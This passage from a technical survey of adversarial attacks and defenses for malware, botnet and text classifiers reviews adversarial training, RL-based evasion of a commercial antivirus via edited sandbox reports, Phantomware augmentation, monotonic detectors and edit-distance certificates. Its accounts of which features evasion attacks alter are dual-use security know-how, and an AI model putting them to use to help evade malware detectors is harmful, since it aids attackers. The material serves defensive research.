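To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured whether the unrealistic and realistic attacks moved each input in the same direction. They used cosine similarity, which attacks on text also use to compare sentences. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

They also measure size, which they call aggressiveness. It is the distance that the attack moves an input, divided by the distance from that input to the nearest real example that the classifier correctly puts in the class the attacker wants. (For text, they compare the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, because the texts themselves have no fixed list of features.)

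| Data | Similarity of direction | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The unrealistic and realistic attacks shifted inputs in similar directions for text and botnets, but not for malware. The features that the attacks changed fit this pattern. On botnets, PGD changed every feature it could, but its largest change, like FENCE's, was to the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, PGD changed nearly all of the 24,222 features, MoEvA2 changed only those that record how often each byte value occurs, and AIMED mostly changed those for the system functions a program imports, along with some of the byte-value features.

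Training on unrealistic attacks doesn't guarantee full protection, even when they change inputs in a similar direction to realistic ones. The directions were as similar for text as for botnets, but training on DeepWordBug's misspellings helped only partly. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that DeepWordBug's examples are less spread out than TextFooler's. On positive film reviews, the total distance of TextFooler's examples from their own centre was 72 percent greater than that of DeepWordBug's.

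The size of the changes explains the results less well than the paper suggests. The paper describes PGD and FENCE as similarly aggressive because their sizes differ by at most 0.41, but on Neris and Virut FENCE moved the inputs about four times as far. Training on PGD still gave full protection, so an unrealistic attack apparently doesn't have to match the size of a realistic one to protect against it. In the malware study, AIMED's changes were on average more than 2,000 times the size of PGD's. The table also gives a standard deviation of 629, printed beside MoEvA2 but probably meant for AIMED, so that average may depend on a few extreme files.

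So the failure on malware could come from the direction of the changes, their tiny size or both. A much larger unrealistic attack would help to separate these explanations, but PGD's changes did not get larger when it was allowed more distance. The detectors and their training also differed. The botnet detector was a neural network trained on fresh attacks throughout, while the malware detector was a random forest retrained on a fixed set. PGD had to attack a separate neural network instead of the forest, because a forest has no gradient. Three fields are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

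Comparing directions can still help a defender who can produce only a few dozen realistic examples. The defender could measure whether an unrealistic attack that takes less compute moves the same inputs in roughly the same way, and then test the retrained detector on the realistic examples.

### Training on edited sandbox reports

A defender might get most of the benefit of training on realistic attacks without building any files, by working out how a real edit would change the features. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *How to Train your Antivirus*, using a detector from a well-known commercial antivirus product. The detector reads a sandbox's report of what a program did, such as the files it opened and the system functions it looked up.

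They first listed the changes an attacker with only the finished program could make to such a report. The attacker can add entries of any kind and replace most kinds, for example by using a different file name, but can't replace system functions or remove anything. A changed file name has to change throughout the report. An agent then used reinforcement learning to find which permitted changes lowered the detector's score, trying different changes and getting a reward when an altered report evaded detection. The researchers retrained the detector on the altered reports and repeated the process 15 times.

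For the final test, they trained a new agent against the finished detector, because the old one would only have repeated tricks the detector had already seen. The table shows how often the new agent succeeded when it could change up to 1,000 or 2,000 entries. An average report has about 1,000 entries.

| Task and training | Success with 1,000 changes | Success with 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless, no attacks in training | 73.8% | 80.2% |
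| Malware or harmless, gradient attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Malware or harmless, permitted changes | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Which family, no attacks in training | 100% | 99.8% |
| Which family, gradient attacks | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Which family, permitted changes | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99 percent throughout. Training on gradient attacks, which could make changes that no program would produce, barely helped, much as training on PGD barely helped against AIMED.

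Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited the reports directly instead of altering the malware and running it again. They calculated that running every version for 150 seconds would take about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. They confirmed on a handful of programs that the changes were possible and left the malware working. They point out that defenders, unlike attackers, don't need a working program, only the features it would have. This only works if the list of permitted changes is right, and such a list is much easier to write for a sandbox report than for 24,222 features of a program file.

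The result has the same limit as EvadeML's 96 percent, because training and testing used the same kinds of change. The researchers exclude changes that remove entries from the report, but an attacker could make such changes by rewriting the source code. The malware in the study also came from only three families.

They present a theorem as a guarantee for the method. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for evading within the allowed number of steps and 0 otherwise. A detector resists a share $p$ of attacks if and only if the best possible agent has an average reward of $1-p$. This is true almost by definition, since the average reward is the success rate. But nobody knows whether a trained agent is the best possible one, so its success rate gives only an upper limit on robustness against these changes. That limit is 80 percent if the agent succeeds 20 percent of the time, and an uninformative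 100 percent if it never succeeds.

### Malware with no evasion to train on

Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, doubts that realistic attacks can be relied on for training at all. For some malicious files, the detector may already catch every working version, so that no evasion exists:

$$\{\,x' \in F(x) : f(\varphi(x')) = \text{harmless}\,\} = \varnothing.$$

No attack can then produce a training example from that file. Even when evasions exist, an attack may run out of time before finding one.

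The logic is correct, but it shows only that such files are possible. Rullo ran eleven attacks against MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, using 285 files, five from each of 57 malware families. Individual attacks failed to find an evasion for between 3.5 and 99 percent of the files. The eleven attacks combined failed on only 1.7 percent, or about five files. Nobody ran the altered files to check that they still worked, so the share without a working evasion could be higher. It could also be lower, because a longer search might have found more evasions.

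If a file has no feasible evasion, a defender worried only about evasion has nothing left to fix for that file. The lack of examples is a problem for Rullo because the aim there is to recognise new variants of a malware family when the defender has seen only a few of its files. The malware's author may create those variants by writing new code, which no edit of the old files would produce.

Phantomware therefore gives up on realistic examples altogether. MalConv turns each file into 128 numbers just before its final decision. The method takes these numbers for a harmless file, $g$, and moves them towards the malware family:

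$$\tilde m = g + \alpha\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ points from the average of the selected harmless files to the average of the family, with more weight on numbers that separate the two well, and $\alpha$ is a random value between 0.1 and 1. The starting points are harmless files that lie close to the family or at the edge of the harmless files as a whole. The result is labelled as malware although it corresponds to no file, and it is used to retrain only the last layer of the network.

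With 50 such points per family, MalConv detected 558 of the 570 newest files, ten from each family, up from 510. In the 23 families where it had missed at least one of these files, the detection rate rose from about 74 to 95 percent. But the share of harmless programs it wrongly flagged also rose, from under 1 percent to between 1 and 8 percent, depending on the family. Lowering the original detector's threshold would also have caught more malware and raised more false alarms, so part of the gain may come simply from flagging more files.

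The retrained detectors also caught 1,886 (96 percent) of 1,961 files that the eleven attacks had produced to fool the original MalConv. An attacker who could test files against the retrained version would probably do better, so the figure doesn't show how well Phantomware resists someone who adapts to it.

Rullo also retrained MalConv on the attacked files without checking that they worked, and this did about as well in 18 of the 23 families. The number of examples mattered less than their variety. For one family, Vflooder, the original detector caught one of the ten test files. Training on five examples from one attack raised the number caught to ten, while training on 49 from another raised it only to four. Ten test files give only a rough measurement, but the pattern agrees with the narrow protection that Tong and colleagues found after training on EvadeML. Rullo cites a study by Zainab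 and colleagues in which adversarial training helped malware detectors in some cases but did not consistently protect them against different kinds of attack.

### A score that added content can't lower

All of these methods depend on the detector generalizing from examples to changes it hasn't seen. A designer can instead build a limit on the attacker into the detector, so that it needs no examples of attacks.

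A monotonic detector does this for attackers who only add content. Its score $g$, with high values meaning "malicious", can't fall when features rise:

$$\varphi_i(x') \ge \varphi_i(x)\ \text{ for every feature } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(\varphi(x')) \ge g(\varphi(x)).$$

If such a detector flags a file, it also flags every version that only gains features, no matter how much content is added. This guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't help with malware the detector missed in the first place.

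The condition is about features, and adding content to a file doesn't always raise them. Added content can't lower a count of scripts, but it lowers the share of bytes with a particular value when the attacker adds other bytes. Many Windows detectors use such shares, so a designer has to leave them out or replace them with counts for the guarantee to hold against added content.

The attacks on PDF detectors show where a monotonic detector's protection would end. MalGAN only adds features, so it could not make such a detector accept a file it had already flagged. EvadeML also deletes and swaps objects, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee stops Reverse Mimicry if the inserted script is enough on its own to make the detector flag a file, because adding harmless content around it cannot reverse that. But Tong and colleagues found that this attack places scripts in paths that SL2013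 and Hidost don't use as features, so those detectors may miss the script. Writing a name in an unusual way also falls outside the guarantee, because it makes a feature disappear without removing anything from the file.

The drawback is that harmless content can no longer count as evidence that a file is safe, which is presumably why the monotonic Windows detector mentioned earlier had many false alarms and caught less malware.

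### Certificates for a limited number of byte edits

Another kind of guarantee covers every change to a file up to a fixed number of edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one byte. One way to obtain it is to make many copies of the file, delete each byte in each copy at random with probability $q$, and run the detector on the results. The file is flagged if the detector flags more than half of the copies.

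Let $S(x)$ be the probability that it flags a random copy of $x$. If $x'$ differs from $x$ by $r$ edits, there is a probability of at least $q^r$ that the random deletions remove every byte that differs. The two copies are then identical and get the same verdict. Therefore

$$S(x') \ge S(x) - (1 - q^r),$$

and the detector must still flag $x'$ if the right-hand side is above one half.

Suppose the detector deletes 99 percent of the bytes and flags 98 percent of the copies. With 65 edits, the right-hand side is 0.98 − 1 + 0.5203 = 0.5003, so the file is safe against any 65 edits, and with 66 the guarantee is gone. Deleting 99.9 percent of the bytes would extend it to 653 edits, provided that the detector still flagged 98 percent of the copies. But it would then have to recognise a program of a million bytes from about a thousand of them. (In practice the detector estimates $S(x)$ from a sample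 of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence and not with certainty.)

The two guarantees cover quite different attackers.

| Change to a file that the detector flags | Monotonic score | Certificate for 65 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10,000 bytes of harmless content | Covered if no feature falls | Not covered |
| Replace 40 bytes anywhere | Covered only if no feature falls | Covered |
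| Remove a component of 2,000 bytes | Not covered if any feature falls | Not covered |

The certificate has the same weakness as a small norm ball, since an attacker can add thousands of bytes to a program as easily as ten. It is most useful when an attacker has little room to make changes, for example because a file format leaves only a few bytes free.

The certificate also covers many versions of the file that no longer work, which does little harm when the file is malware. But changing a few bytes can make some harmless programs harmful. A certificate that the verdict "harmless" will survive any 65 edits to such a program would guarantee a wrong answer, as happened with the digit classifier whose proof covered images of other digits. A designer can avoid this by issuing certificates only for files that the detector flags as malicious.
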